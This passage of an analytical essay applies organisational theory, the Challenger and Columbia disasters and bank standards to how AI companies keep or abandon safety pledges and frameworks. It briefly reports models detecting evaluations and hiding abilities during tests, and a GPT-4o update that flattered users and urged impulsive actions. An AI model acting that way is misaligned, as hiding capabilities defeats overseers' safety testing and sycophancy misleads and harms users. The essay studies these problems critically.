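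Identity helps to explain why managers first saw a policing problem, and why they later responded like engineers, by building something. It explains the timing less well. The Port Authority changed course only after it had lost its legal tool and received bad press, as a purely self-interested organisation might have done. An identity theorist would answer that the bad press hurt because employees believed they worked for an unusually ethical organisation and didn't like reading that it was cruel. With a single case, it's hard to say how much of the change was due to hurt pride and how much to ordinary public relations.

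By the end, the Port Authority's employees could still call themselves ethical fixers, although they were now fixing a problem they had once considered outside their responsibility. In *Organizational identity, image, and adaptive instability*, Gioia, Schultz and Corley (2000) use this sort of change to dispute the idea that identity endures. They argue that the labels last but members gradually come to mean something different by them, which makes identity fairly fluid and helps organisations adapt.

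MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Organizational Identity Trap* describes work by Hamid Bouchikhi and John Kimberly on once-thriving companies that failed to adapt because the necessary change clashed with their core identity. Since the examples are companies that failed to adapt, we can't learn from them how many others with equally strong identities changed without much trouble. In *Identity Transitions via Subtle Adaptive Sensemaking*, Rerup, Gioia and Corley followed one organisation for ten years, from its founding to its end. Its members came to realise that they couldn't be the organisation they wanted to be, because different groups inside and outside expected different things of it.

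### From founding story to pledge

OpenAI's founders presented it as a laboratory that would develop AI openly and for everyone's benefit. Anthropic's founders worked there and, according to Futurism, left because they felt the company had gone astray by accepting billions from Microsoft and no longer sharing its technology. This founding story includes all three of Albert and Whetten's claims: Anthropic is careful (its central character), unlike OpenAI (its difference), and has been so since 2021 (its continuity).

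Someone has to turn a company's story about itself into a rule before engineers can know what to do. Anthropic did this in September 2023, when it promised to stop training any model that it couldn't make safe enough. After that, employees could point to a written description of what a careful company does.

Hiring makes such a rule harder to drop, since everyone who joined Anthropic for its responsible practices is a potential objector. Rituals, such as retelling stories of past sacrifices, also help keep the rule in place. Amodei has often said that in the summer of 2022 he held back a powerful model because he was worried about its risks, and that OpenAI took the headlines when it released ChatGPT a few months later. Futurism calls this mythologising, and it may be, but new employees who hear the story learn what the company expects of them. Public claims add pressure too, because customers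 and journalists who come to think of Anthropic as the safe AI company complain when it seems to act out of character, and its employees read the complaints.

Yet the founding story can also justify dropping the pledge. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) describes Anthropic's aim as a middle way between refusing to build AI and building it recklessly fast. If careful people refused, the world would lose the benefits of AI or authoritarian governments would control it. Anthropic would instead show that a careful company could succeed commercially, so that others would start to compete on safety. To do that, it has to stay near the front, because rivals are unlikely to copy a company that has fallen behind. So an employee who wants to keep a pause pledge and a colleague who wants to drop it can both appeal to the reasons Anthropic exists.

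When Anthropic removed the pledge in February 2026, it argued that responsible developers that paused while others continued would lose their ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, denied that this was a U-turn. Seven months later, Amodei used the same founding story to support a stricter promise, that Anthropic would give outside evaluators access like that of employees whether or not its rivals did. Both positions are consistent with wanting a race to the top, which suggests that the phrase alone does little to determine which pledges the company makes or keeps. Amodei's essay is also a chief executive's account of his own company, so it is better evidence of what he wants employees to believe than of what they believe.

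OpenAI's name has outlasted its meaning, since the company keeps most of its leading technology closed. Its mission is so broad that employees would find it hard to say that a given decision betrays the company's identity. The promise in its 2018 charter to help a careful rival is much more specific, so employees would find it harder to excuse breaking it.

### Adding identity to the numbers

In the numerical example used for the incentive view, the company breaks its pledge to pause because it would lose 10 by pausing alone and only 4 by breaking the pledge. Suppose its members see the pledge as part of who they are, and the shame and lost purpose from breaking it would add a further loss of 7. Breaking the pledge would then mean a total loss of 11, compared with 10 for pausing, so the company pauses.

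Like the heavier penalty in that example, this makes the pledge reliable but lowers its expected value to −0.5, so a company seeking only gain would not have adopted it. A company that has such a pledge may have had founders who wanted it for its own sake and accepted the loss. Alternatively, it may have adopted the pledge before anyone was attached to it, when it expected to gain 0.7 by making the promise and breaking it if necessary. The identity cost of 7 then built up through hiring and public claims. March and Olsen describe this pattern, in which people start out calculating and end up following rules. This second explanation requires that managers did not foresee the identity cost, since otherwise they would have avoided the pledge.

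An identity cost below 6 won't make the company pause alone, but it can still affect the decision when the company is unsure what its rival will do. With an identity cost of 2, the penalty for breaking the pledge is 6, and the company will pause if it is just over 50% confident that the rival will too, down from the original 75%. A modest attachment to the pledge could therefore make a joint pause easier to arrange.

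This argument depends on members continuing to see a breach as a betrayal. If leaders persuade them that the company can serve its purpose better without the pledge, breaking it no longer conflicts with the company's identity, and the company breaks it, as before. If members come to believe that pausing would itself betray the mission, identity becomes a reason to break the pledge. A company with a strong identity can't easily break its word, so its leaders have more reason than most to put effort into reinterpreting the pledge.

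### More than an extra cost

Constructivists argue that identity can stop a company from even considering breaking its pledge, whereas an economist could accept every number above and still treat identity as another item in the calculation. If identity only adds 7 to the cost of breaking the pledge, the company will keep it when pausing costs 10 and break it when pausing costs 12. But if nobody at the company would think of breaking the pledge, the rise from 10 to 12 changes nothing. On the constructivist view, the company should keep its pledge as the cost of pausing rises, then abandon it quite suddenly if members change their minds about what it means.

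Identity may also affect what a company counts as a loss. The figure of 10 is based on the assumption that the company minds being overtaken. But if OpenAI's employees took their 2018 charter literally, they would see helping a careful rival finish first as a success. Two companies with the same rivals and customers could then face quite different losses, so an economist could not assume that one company's numbers applied to the other.

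Outsiders need to know what people said when they made a decision to tell whether they saw an option as forbidden or only as disadvantageous. Anthropic's leaders' statements about the pause pledge sound like calculation. Kaplan told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", which is an argument about results. However, he was talking about results for the safety of the world, and not only for Anthropic's revenue. People can follow the logic of consequences without being selfish, and a company may even pride itself on weighing consequences carefully, in which case a good enough argument can always lead it to reconsider a pledge.

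### Whether the view can be wrong

Critics can fairly object that the identity view seems able to explain any outcome. Its defenders can say that a company kept a pledge because the pledge was part of its identity, or dropped one because members had reinterpreted that identity. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic gave up its pause pledge but refused to give up its limits on military use. A defender can say that the limits expressed what Anthropic is, whereas the pause pledge was only a means to an end. Had Anthropic kept the pause pledge and given up the limits, the same defender could have said that the pledge expressed its identity and the limits were only a means. The incentive view has the same problem when it explains companies' choices by reputation.

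Finnemore and Sikkink suggest measuring a norm separately from the behaviour it is supposed to explain. Norms lead people to justify their actions, and researchers can study those justifications. For example, the United States showed that it recognised a norm against land mines when it explained why it felt compelled to keep using them in South Korea. For AI companies, researchers could collect old essays, job advertisements and interviews with staff. They could then rank a company's pledges by how often members gave them as a reason for joining, and predict which ones it would fight hardest to keep. If the company dropped a pledge at the top of the list without much argument but kept one near the bottom, the identity view would be wrong about that company. Public justifications are often written to please, so private messages and minutes would be better evidence, as they were for Tannenwald.

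If identity is as fluid as Gioia and colleagues believe, it may follow a company's behaviour, in which case it can't explain that behaviour. For identity to hold a company to its pledge, members' idea of the company has to change more slowly than the pressures on it. If members start to reinterpret a pledge only after it has become expensive to keep, the expense probably explains the change, and identity affects only how the company words the announcement.

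## The view that companies adopt the pledges others expect

One explanation from sociology is that companies adopt safety pledges because outsiders expect them to and see companies with pledges as more legitimate. The managers who approve a pledge may do so without cynicism, because they notice that every serious competitor has a safety framework and feel that they ought to have one too.

Organisations in the same line of business have similar departments, policies and job titles partly because these are efficient. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that organisations also adopt them to match society's ready-made ideas of what a proper organisation contains, such as a personnel department or a safety programme. They call these ideas "myths" because people assume they are rational without checking whether they work. An organisation that follows them gains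 trust, funding and a better chance of survival, and avoids looking negligent.

### Policies as ceremony

Meyer and Rowan use safety rules as one of their examples. A company that puts up No Smoking signs protects itself against charges of negligence, even if nobody enforces the rule. Similarly, economic forecasts can reassure investors even if nobody reads or believes them, and if a plan fails, managers can cite them as proof that they decided prudently. An AI company could use its safety framework in the same way after an accident.

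Rules that an organisation adopts for appearances often get in the way of its work. Meyer and Rowan argue that organisations usually cope by decoupling, which means leaving a gap between a stated policy and practice, or between a practice and the goal it is meant to serve. They keep their goals vague, leave the work to professionals and avoid collecting figures on results. Hospitals, for example, promise to treat patients and try to ignore information on how many they cure. Organisations also minimise inspections, since an inspector might find the gap. Outsiders such as accrediting agencies often cooperate by accepting credentials at face value.

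Decoupling is not necessarily fraud. Employees who believe in the organisation often work hard behind the scenes to make things run properly. Meyer and Rowan take no position on whether decoupling does more harm than good.

They expect more of it where outsiders can't easily judge the product. Customers can inspect a car much more easily than an education. An AI company's customers can tell fairly quickly whether a model writes good code, but they can't see whether the company would really stop training at a danger threshold. So we should expect AI companies to manage their models' abilities more closely than their safety promises.

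OpenAI's agreements with four outside assessors in November 2026 fit this prediction, since none of the assessors is assigned to check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. But limits on access could have a more ordinary explanation. Mowshowitz points out that even a well-meaning company has intellectual property to protect, which makes it expensive and annoying to let evaluators see everything.

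### Two kinds of gap

Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, separate two kinds of decoupling. In policy–practice decoupling, an organisation doesn't do what its policy requires. In means–ends decoupling, it does what the policy requires, but the work has little or no clear connection to the goal. Bromley and Powell think means–ends decoupling has become the more common and more important kind, because outsiders now press organisations harder to follow their own policies.

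The Seoul pledge of May 2024 is an example of the gap between policy and practice in AI. Its signatories, eventually twenty, agreed to publish frontier safety frameworks, but by December 2025 at least eight still didn't have one that METR recognised. Some may have decided that their models were too weak to need a framework, although they had promised to publish one.

A means–ends gap can arise in safety testing. A company might promise to test each new model for dangerous abilities, and do so on schedule. But Rost (2026) points out in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that recent models can detect when they are being evaluated and adjust their behaviour. If a model hides an ability during the test, the company has kept its promise but wrongly concludes that the model lacks it. Rost adds that full access to the model's weights and training logs doesn't solve this problem. Greater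 openness is a good remedy for a company's failure to run its tests, but it helps much less when the tests don't work.

Only seven of the twelve frameworks in METR's comparison include a plan to draw out a model's full capabilities during testing, so that the results don't underestimate them. The companies behind the other five could follow their frameworks exactly and still miss a dangerous ability.

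Bromley and Powell expect means–ends decoupling to make organisations more complicated, keep them permanently in reform and divert resources from their main goals. AI companies do revise their policies often. By December 2025 Google DeepMind was on the third version of its framework, and all twelve companies had included some provision for updates. But a company that took its framework very seriously would also revise it often, because AI changes quickly. It would be more worrying if safety staff spent most of their time on reports that never changed a decision.

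Jacob Metcalf, Emanuel Moss and danah boyd found both kinds of gap before any frontier safety framework existed. For *Owning Ethics* (2019), they interviewed people whom Silicon Valley companies had put in charge of ethics. These employees had to answer outside critics while working within the industry's usual assumptions that talented engineers can sort out ethical problems themselves, that the solutions are technical, and that the market limits what a company can do.

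In 2023 Sanna Ali and colleagues published a study of employees who were trying to build AI ethics into products. They found that companies' policies, practices and outcomes did not match. The employees struggled to get attention for ethics in companies organised around product launches, and they couldn't easily express ethics in the metrics that managers rewarded. Frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships they relied on, so anyone who raised a problem took a personal risk. Both studies rely heavily on the accounts of people whose job was to ask companies to do more about ethics, and a product manager might have described the same meetings differently. Both also cover an earlier period, when ethics teams had no published thresholds to cite.

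### How the frameworks spread

*The iron cage revisited* (DiMaggio and Powell, 2000; first published 1983) describes three pressures that make organisations alike. Coercive pressure comes from governments and others that an organisation depends on. Mimetic pressure comes from uncertainty, which leads organisations to copy others that seem successful. Normative pressure comes from professionals, who learn the same standards and carry them from one employer to the next. DiMaggio and Powell find it paradoxical that managers who rationally try to change their organisations end up making them more alike.

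All three pressures seem to have helped frontier safety frameworks to spread:

| Step | Most likely pressure | Another possible reason |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023: Anthropic publishes the first framework, using a concept from METR | Normative | Its founders wanted to set an example |
| By May 2024: OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish their own | Mimetic | They thought it was a good idea |
| May 2024: sixteen companies promise frameworks at the Seoul summit | Coercive, though without penalties | No company wanted to be missing from the list |
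| By December 2025: the total reaches twelve | Mimetic, plus the Seoul promise | Stronger models made the risks more pressing |
| July 2025: the EU publishes a Code of Practice to help companies comply with its AI Act | Coercive | Signing may be the simplest way to comply |
| September 2025: California enacts SB 53 | Coercive | Some companies already did most of what it requires |
| December 2025: New York's governor signs the RAISE Act, which also covers safety policies | Coercive | New York's rules overlap with California's |

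The sorting is rough because the same step often fits more than one pressure. Research on other industries gives some support to the mimetic entries. Heugens and Lander (2007), in *Testing the Strength of the Iron Cage*, combined the results of many earlier studies and found strong evidence that organisations become alike by copying each other, but mixed evidence for coercive and normative pressure.

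Companies can also copy each other because they have learned something useful, and the contents of the frameworks help a little in distinguishing this from copying to meet expectations. All twelve frameworks describe some oversight and some safeguards for released models, but only nine set the capability thresholds that make an if-then commitment possible. Cohere's framework mostly covers problems such as malware, illegal discrimination and insecure code. These may well be the right risks for Cohere to focus on, but they are quite different from the catastrophes that frontier frameworks were invented to prevent. The idea of having a framework seems to have spread more easily than agreement on what to put in it, as the institutional view predicts.

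When legislators wrote rules about the frameworks, they used much of the companies' own vocabulary. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk, and allows those thresholds to have several tiers. The EU code asks companies to define measurable tiers of risk based on what models can do, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. Meyer and Rowan's essay also describes how powerful organisations try to turn their own procedures into rules for everyone, as car makers do when they try to influence the legal standards for an adequate car.

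Anthropic does this openly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed five principles for a law on frontier AI, including independent audits and limits on the speed of AI development, and announced that Anthropic had begun to follow them voluntarily. A company would do this if it sincerely wanted everyone to be more careful, but also if it wanted its rivals to compete under rules it already met.

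Laws can also lead companies to write ceremonial documents. Mowshowitz takes Anthropic's separate compliance document for SB 53 as evidence that a company will, if necessary, write one document for the law and another "for real". If he is right, regulators read the ceremonial document.

### Recruits as messengers

Normative pressure only reaches a company if people convey it. In Amodei's account of the race to the top, recruits do so when they tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic. He says customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect, and he compares the process to Adam Smith's invisible hand because it is decentralised and people underestimate it.

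The mechanism is plausible, since AI companies compete for a small number of researchers. But this account is a chief executive's recollection, and he doesn't name the practices or the companies. A rival can also become more interested in a practice without adopting it. Mowshowitz worries that candidates who want to seem a good fit for Anthropic will praise the practice even if they don't care about it, which would give other companies a false impression of how much it matters.

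Job candidates can praise a company only for what they have heard about, so a rival that wants to win them back has most reason to copy what outsiders can see. It might publish a safety framework and do very little to put it into practice. However, recruits can check this better than customers can. Those who join because of the framework will soon find out whether anyone uses it, and disappointed researchers can leave and tell their friends.

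Amodei's mechanism also gives companies a reason to differ. Once every company has adopted a practice, the practice no longer helps any one of them recruit, so a company that wants to stand out has to find something new. This fits Beckert's (2010) argument that the pressures DiMaggio and Powell describe can make organisations less alike as well as more alike. Amodei admits that a company that stays ahead to influence its rivals also speeds up the whole field.

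Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its AI models, which THE Journal reported in September 2026, looks more like imitation. Anthropic and OpenAI had already published long documents on how their models should behave. Microsoft's draft requires models to let people shut them down, and to fail at a task rather than get around the rules to finish it. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and planned a revised version to guide its work from 2027. Meyer and Rowan list the promise of reform among the ways organisations deal with a gap between their rules and their work. The drawback, they note, is that the organisation more or less admits its present arrangements aren't good enough.

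### When talk traps the talker

Some researchers in the same tradition think decoupling often doesn't last, because a company that keeps repeating a promise finds it increasingly awkward not to keep it. Their best example is the Equator Principles, a voluntary standard for banks to judge the social and environmental risks of large projects such as dams, mines and power plants. In the early 2000s, campaigners attacked ABN AMRO, Barclays, Citigroup and WestLB for financing projects that damaged the environment, such as logging and palm oil production. These four banks and six others launched the standard in June 2003.

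The standard spread much as safety frameworks did later. By September 2011, seventy institutions had adopted it, and it covered about 80% of international project lending. Critics complained that a bank could join by issuing a press release. A bank could also avoid the rules by putting a project in a lower risk category or calling the loan corporate finance. One banker recalled meeting people from a member bank who were surprised to hear that the bank had to train its project finance staff about the environment.

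In *Talking the Talk, Moral Entrapment, Creeping Commitment?* (2012), Haack, Schoeneborn and Wickert studied how people talked about the standard over time. They interviewed 34 bankers, campaigners and other experts, eight of them twice, and analysed more than 750 public documents from 2003 to 2010. Until about 2006, the banks mostly talked about how many institutions had joined and why the standard was good for business. From 2007 they talked more about putting it into practice, promising training, new procedures and public reports, and used many of the same terms as their critics.

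Interviewees also described the standard as a "Trojan horse". Banks hired sustainability specialists to apply it, and these specialists then pushed for changes well beyond project finance. They met resistance from colleagues who saw the rules as a threat to business, so they worked with campaigners outside the bank. Ethics staff in technology companies faced similar resistance. Outside allies and a public standard to quote might have strengthened their position.

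Haack and colleagues caution that their statistics describe a change in what banks said and can't establish that criticism caused it. The banks made many of their new promises in the future tense and left it unclear how they would carry them out. A campaigner told the researchers that banks would resist an idea at first, then return some years later with a "very much watered down" version. The Trojan horse story appeared only twice in the public documents and came mostly from interviews, some of them with people who would like to believe it describes their own role.

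There was also a gap between means and ends. One campaign group noted that a bank had financed 20 projects and turned down 66 others under the principles, but that nobody knew whether either set of decisions had done any good. A bank's own talk can lead it to follow a rule more faithfully without improving the rule.

In *CSR as Aspirational Talk*, Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen (2013) defend companies that promise more on corporate social responsibility (CSR) than they currently do. They argue that ambitious talk can lead to improvement even if the company never fully lives up to it, so critics who punish every unmet promise may teach companies to promise less. Emerald Publishing's *Companies need to be ambitious with their CSR strategies. This is why* describes Lisa Koep's interviews with corporate responsibility staff in Britain, Ireland and the United States. One executive called public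 statements a "commitment device", though people whose job is to write such statements have some reason to believe in them.

*Talk-action Dynamics* (2021), a later paper by the same three researchers, looks more closely at how talk could lead to action. It starts from the philosopher John Austin's point that some statements do things as well as describing them. A company that says "we promise" has made a promise, even if nobody is listening. But the further effects depend on other people, and the company can't control them. Employees may quote the promise in a budget meeting, journalists may ask about it a year later, or everyone may forget it. OpenAI's pledge of 20% of its compute went through all of this in under two years. The Superalignment team could ask for the compute and senators wrote about the pledge, but the team didn't get what was promised.

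### Telling empty talk from unfinished work

A gap between what a company says and what it does looks much the same from outside whether the company is pretending or still trying to close the gap. *Faking it or muddling through?* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012) draws on 359 interviews with people inside and outside 17 multinational companies. Companies under identical pressure decoupled their words from their practice in different ways and for different reasons. Some gaps were intentional, and others emerged because different parts of a company responded without central coordination.

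We can't learn much from checking an AI company's compliance once, so it is better to track how the gap between its policy and its practice changes. If the company was sincere but disorganised, the gap should shrink after someone points it out. If the policy was only for show, the company is more likely to respond with a new document and withhold the information critics would need to check it. Companies should also move from promising what they will do to reporting what they have done. Microsoft can show this in 2027, when outsiders can ask which models it trained under its code and what it changed as a result.

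It also matters whether anyone is employed to carry out the pledge. The banks' specialists had a reason to keep bringing up the Equator Principles because their job was to apply them. If an AI company appoints someone to carry out its framework, with a budget and the power to delay a launch, that person will complain when the company ignores it. Probably nobody will complain if the company gives the task to its communications department instead.

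The banks had all signed the same text, and from 2004 a network that grew to 36 campaign groups monitored them. A bank could look for a loophole in an inconvenient rule, but it couldn't rewrite the standard on its own. An AI company, by contrast, can rewrite its own framework, as Anthropic did when it removed its pause pledge. AI companies are therefore more likely to be held to what they say if somebody else controls the wording. SB 53 only partly limits a company's control, because it requires the company to follow its published framework but lets it decide much of what the framework promises.

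## The view that pledges wear away in everyday work

On the culture view, small exceptions wear a pledge away. Nothing bad happens after the first few, so they become the usual way of working. Suppose a restaurant serves slightly doubtful cod and nobody falls ill. The next week's cod smells a little worse, but the staff compare it with last week's, which made nobody ill, and serve it too. By autumn the kitchen is serving fish that everyone there would have thrown out in the spring, and the owner still sincerely tells customers that it's fresh.

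When a pledge wears away gradually, practice matches the policy at first, so a company's good record in the first years is only weak evidence of how it will behave later.

### What people take for granted

Edgar Schein, a psychologist at MIT, divided culture into three levels in *Organizational Culture and Leadership* (1985). Artefacts are what a visitor can see, such as offices, job titles and documents. Espoused values are what members say they believe. Underlying assumptions are beliefs that members no longer notice or discuss, and they guide most of what members do.

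At an AI company, the safety framework is an artefact, and "we don't release unsafe models" is an espoused value. An underlying assumption might be that a model is ready once it passes its tests, or that a worried colleague should produce numbers to support the concern. Schein thought that groups acquire such assumptions when a way of working succeeds so often that members stop seeing it as a choice and teach it to newcomers. A company with a run of trouble-free launches may therefore conclude that its precautions are adequate when it has only been lucky.

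### How NASA got used to damaged O-rings

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of its booster rockets. Each booster was a stack of steel cases, and two rubber O-rings sealed each joint, the second as a backup for the first.

The designers did not expect hot gas to touch the O-rings that sealed the booster joints. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident traced how NASA and Morton Thiokol, the contractor that built the boosters, came to accept a much lower standard. In a 1977 test, pressure bent the joint open when it should have closed, which weakened the seal. Thiokol's engineers doubted that this would cause significant problems. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, wrote that leaving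 the design unchanged was unacceptable. NASA fitted larger rings and thicker shims but kept the basic design.

On the shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, hot gas eroded a primary ring by 0.053 inches (1.3 mm), and nobody reported this at the next top-level readiness review. In December 1982, after more tests, Marshall accepted that the backup ring might not work once the joint had opened. It moved the joint from "Criticality 1R", for parts with a backup, to "Criticality 1", for parts whose failure alone could destroy the shuttle. NASA's rules required a backup, so officials signed a waiver in March 1983, less than a week before the next launch. Several managers still believed that the backup would work in all but extreme cases, and some documents listed the joint as 1R long afterwards.

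In February 1984 two primary rings came back damaged from a single flight. Thiokol had calculated that gas could erode at most 0.090 inches of a ring, and in a laboratory test a ring still sealed with 0.095 inches missing. Such damage had violated the design in 1981, but it now fell within a safety margin, and NASA approved the next flight while formally accepting that some erosion might occur.

One of NASA's safety checks was probably making the joint problems worse. Technicians tested the rings for leaks by pumping air into the joint, and in early 1984 NASA raised the pressure to 200 pounds per square inch, from 50 or 100 on most earlier flights. Engineers at Marshall and Thiokol suspected that the air was blowing holes in the protective putty and letting jets of hot gas through. The joints between cases had problems on only one of the first nine flights, but on more than half of the missions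 after the change.

In January 1985 a shuttle launched after three exceptionally cold nights, with its joints at 53°F (12°C). Soot got past the primary rings, and heat reached a backup ring. Engineers realised they needed data on how cold affected the rings. But the work had low priority, partly because such weather seemed unlikely to return, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) on a later shuttle disaster.

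That July, after the backup ring in a different joint was damaged, NASA imposed a launch constraint, a formal restriction on further flights. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, waived it six times in a row, and the senior officials who approved launches did not know about the constraint or the waivers. In a memo reproduced by the Online Ethics Center, Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly wrote to his vice-president on 31 July that the company had mistakenly accepted flying "without fear of failure".

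### The night before the launch

On 27 January 1986, forecasters expected about 26°F (−3°C) at launch time the next morning. Thiokol's engineers feared that cold, stiff rings would be too slow to fill the gap as the joint opened. Boisjoly compared using them to pushing a brick, rather than a sponge, into a crack. That evening, 34 people at three sites joined a telephone conference, and Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president for engineering, recommended against launching below 53°F, the coldest temperature on any previous flight.

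Marshall's managers objected. One said he was appalled, but that he wouldn't launch against Thiokol's advice. Mulloy asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. Someone pointed out that a flight at 75°F had leaked soot, so cold was not obviously to blame. Boisjoly replied that the cold flight had leaked far more. But when the others asked him to quantify his concern, he couldn't, because he and a colleague still didn't have the measurements they had been trying to get since October.

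Thiokol's team left the call for half an hour to confer. Arnold Thompson, another engineer, sketched the joint for the managers, and Boisjoly showed them photographs of the soot. Both stopped when they saw they were not persuading the managers. A senior manager then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers reversed the recommendation without polling the engineers. When someone at Marshall asked whether anyone had anything to add, nobody spoke. Challenger launched the next morning with its joints at about 31°F.

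Lund told the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident that Thiokol had always had to show NASA that it was ready to fly, but that evening "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready." This was impossible because, as the physicist and commission member Richard Feynman pointed out, five of the seals held even in the cold, so a proof that they would all fail would have been wrong.

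### Drift or decision

In *System Effects*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan attributes the launch to what she calls the normalisation of deviance, in which a group comes to accept repeated departures from its own safety standard. The shuttle was an experimental vehicle and something went wrong on every mission, so a scorched ring didn't stand out. A flight with damage was often followed by one with little or none, which persuaded engineers that they had fixed the problem. Senior officials relied on the project teams for their analysis, so the reviews that were supposed to challenge the teams mostly ratified their conclusions. Vaughan calls this structural secrecy, because the organisation's structure hid how serious the problem was even though nobody was concealing it.

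Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* quotes Vaughan as saying that the apparent violations she examined turned out to follow NASA's rules, although she had at first suspected managers of breaking them. Waivers, for example, were a formal procedure. People who had completed every step could believe they had done everything possible for safety.

Schedule and budget pressure alone can't explain this record. Under the same pressure, NASA halted launches, sometimes for months, over faults it recognised as deadly, such as a cracked fuel duct, but it saw the O-rings as a nuisance. The pressure still mattered because it left little time or money to study problems that NASA had already classified as minor.

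The sociologist Charles Perrow thought that Vaughan attributed too much to culture and too little to managers' power over engineers. His objection is strong for the evening before the launch, when engineers told their managers that launching was dangerous and the managers overruled them. Calling that decision drift seems too kind. The objection is weaker for the years before, since even Boisjoly testified that bench tests had made him comfortable with flying in normal weather. By January 1986 the managers could cite 24 safe returns, several with damaged rings, as a reason to launch.

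### Columbia and practical drift

On 1 February 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, again killing all seven people on board. A piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank and hit the wing 82 seconds after launch. The shuttle's design did not allow for this, but NASA had come to treat foam damage as a maintenance problem. In October 2002 an unusually large piece had struck a booster. Managers gave that case a lower status than earlier ones and postponed the deadline for a fix until after Columbia's flight.

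While Columbia was in orbit, engineers asked for images of the wing. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, managers told them to demonstrate a "mandatory need", which they could hardly do without the images. As with Challenger, the people with doubts had to prove that the shuttle was unsafe.

NASA made many changes after 1986, but its new safety office never got direct authority over safety staff at the space centres, and the shuttle programme lost 40% of its purchasing power in the decade before the Columbia accident. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that after 87 flights without a major accident, practices from before Challenger had returned, and that NASA's culture had "as much to do with this accident as the foam". The board's findings don't independently support Vaughan's theory because, according to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*, she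 worked for the board and largely wrote its chapter comparing the two disasters. But the downgraded warnings and the refused images are facts that don't depend on her theory.

Scott Snook, a US Army officer who became a scholar of organisations, described a related process, which he called practical drift, in *Friendly Fire* (2000). In April 1994 two American fighter pilots shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq in clear daylight, killing 26 people. The written rules required fighters to sweep the area before any other aircraft entered, but helicopter crews had long been going in first. The helicopters and fighters were also on different radio frequencies. Each unit had adapted the rules to its own work and assumed that the others still followed them.

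NASA's engineers discussed the O-rings for years and changed the official assessment of the risk. In Iraq, the written rules stayed the same, and hardly anyone noticed that practice had moved away from them. An AI company could drift in either way. After each safe launch, it might formally raise the amount of risk it accepts. Or its policy staff might go on describing a test that no one runs, because the research team assumes the product team is doing it.

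### Whether culture can make dangerous systems safe

Some organisations do dangerous work for years with few accidents. In the 1980s Karlene Roberts and her colleagues at Berkeley began to study several of these "high-reliability organisations", including American aircraft carriers. In a story often told in this research, a sailor on the carrier Carl Vinson reported that he had lost a tool on the flight deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in. Officers sent the planes in the air to land elsewhere, and the crew searched until they found the tool. The next day the officers commended the sailor at a formal ceremony.

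The organisational researchers Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe call this attitude a preoccupation with failure. Organisations with this attitude treat a near miss as a warning, whereas NASA treated a damaged ring that held as evidence of a safety margin. Weick and Sutcliffe also found that in an emergency such organisations let whoever knows most make the decision, regardless of rank. If Thiokol had done this, Boisjoly and Thompson would probably have stopped the launch.

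Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have serious accidents however good their culture is. Their parts affect each other in ways nobody expected (complexity), and trouble spreads before anyone can intervene (tight coupling). Adding safety devices can create new interactions, as the O-ring leak check seems to have done. Perrow also thought that complex systems need operators who are free to improvise, that tightly coupled systems need strict central control, and that no organisation can fully provide both. High-reliability researchers reply that aircraft carrier crews switch between the two.

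Safety records cannot easily settle this dispute. Roberts and her colleagues chose organisations with good records, some of which may have been lucky, and Perrow can answer any run of safe years by saying that the accident is still to come. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan looked instead for near misses in the US military's handling of nuclear weapons. He found many, along with a habit of explaining them away, and concluded that Perrow was closer to the truth. Carriers can also stop work to look for a missing tool without losing customers to a competitor, an advantage that AI companies lack.

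Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) apply this literature to AI in *Unsafe at any AUC*. (AUC is a common score for how well a model performs.) They think culture matters but warn companies against treating it as something they can install, like an operating system. For example, a company might appoint an official critic to argue against each launch, but experiments have found that such devil's advocates have limited effects when their dissent isn't authentic or when colleagues see it as a procedure. A critic needs independence, information, protection from retaliation and influence over the decision. The same caution applies to the "risk culture" scores in some assessments of safety frameworks, because a company can add a role or a training course far more easily than it can change what people assume.

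Challenger showed that letting people raise concerns isn't enough either. Kroll and colleagues argue that a concern has force when the organisation has agreed beforehand to treat it as decisive. Their example is the "error budgets" that large technology companies use to keep their services running. If a team promises that its service will work 99.9% of the time, the service can be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Once those minutes are used up, the team stops launching new features. Executives can usually override the rule, but the culture is meant to make this awkward. The method works partly because failures embarrass the company quickly. Where safety conflicts with a company's interests even in the long run, Kroll and colleagues expect it to need outside pressure such as regulation, and they describe how business pressure led Boeing to suppress safety work on the 737 MAX.

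### The sycophantic update to GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, many of them for personal advice. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models explicitly discourage sycophancy.

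In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI first attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. A few days later, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a fuller account. The GPT‑4o update combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

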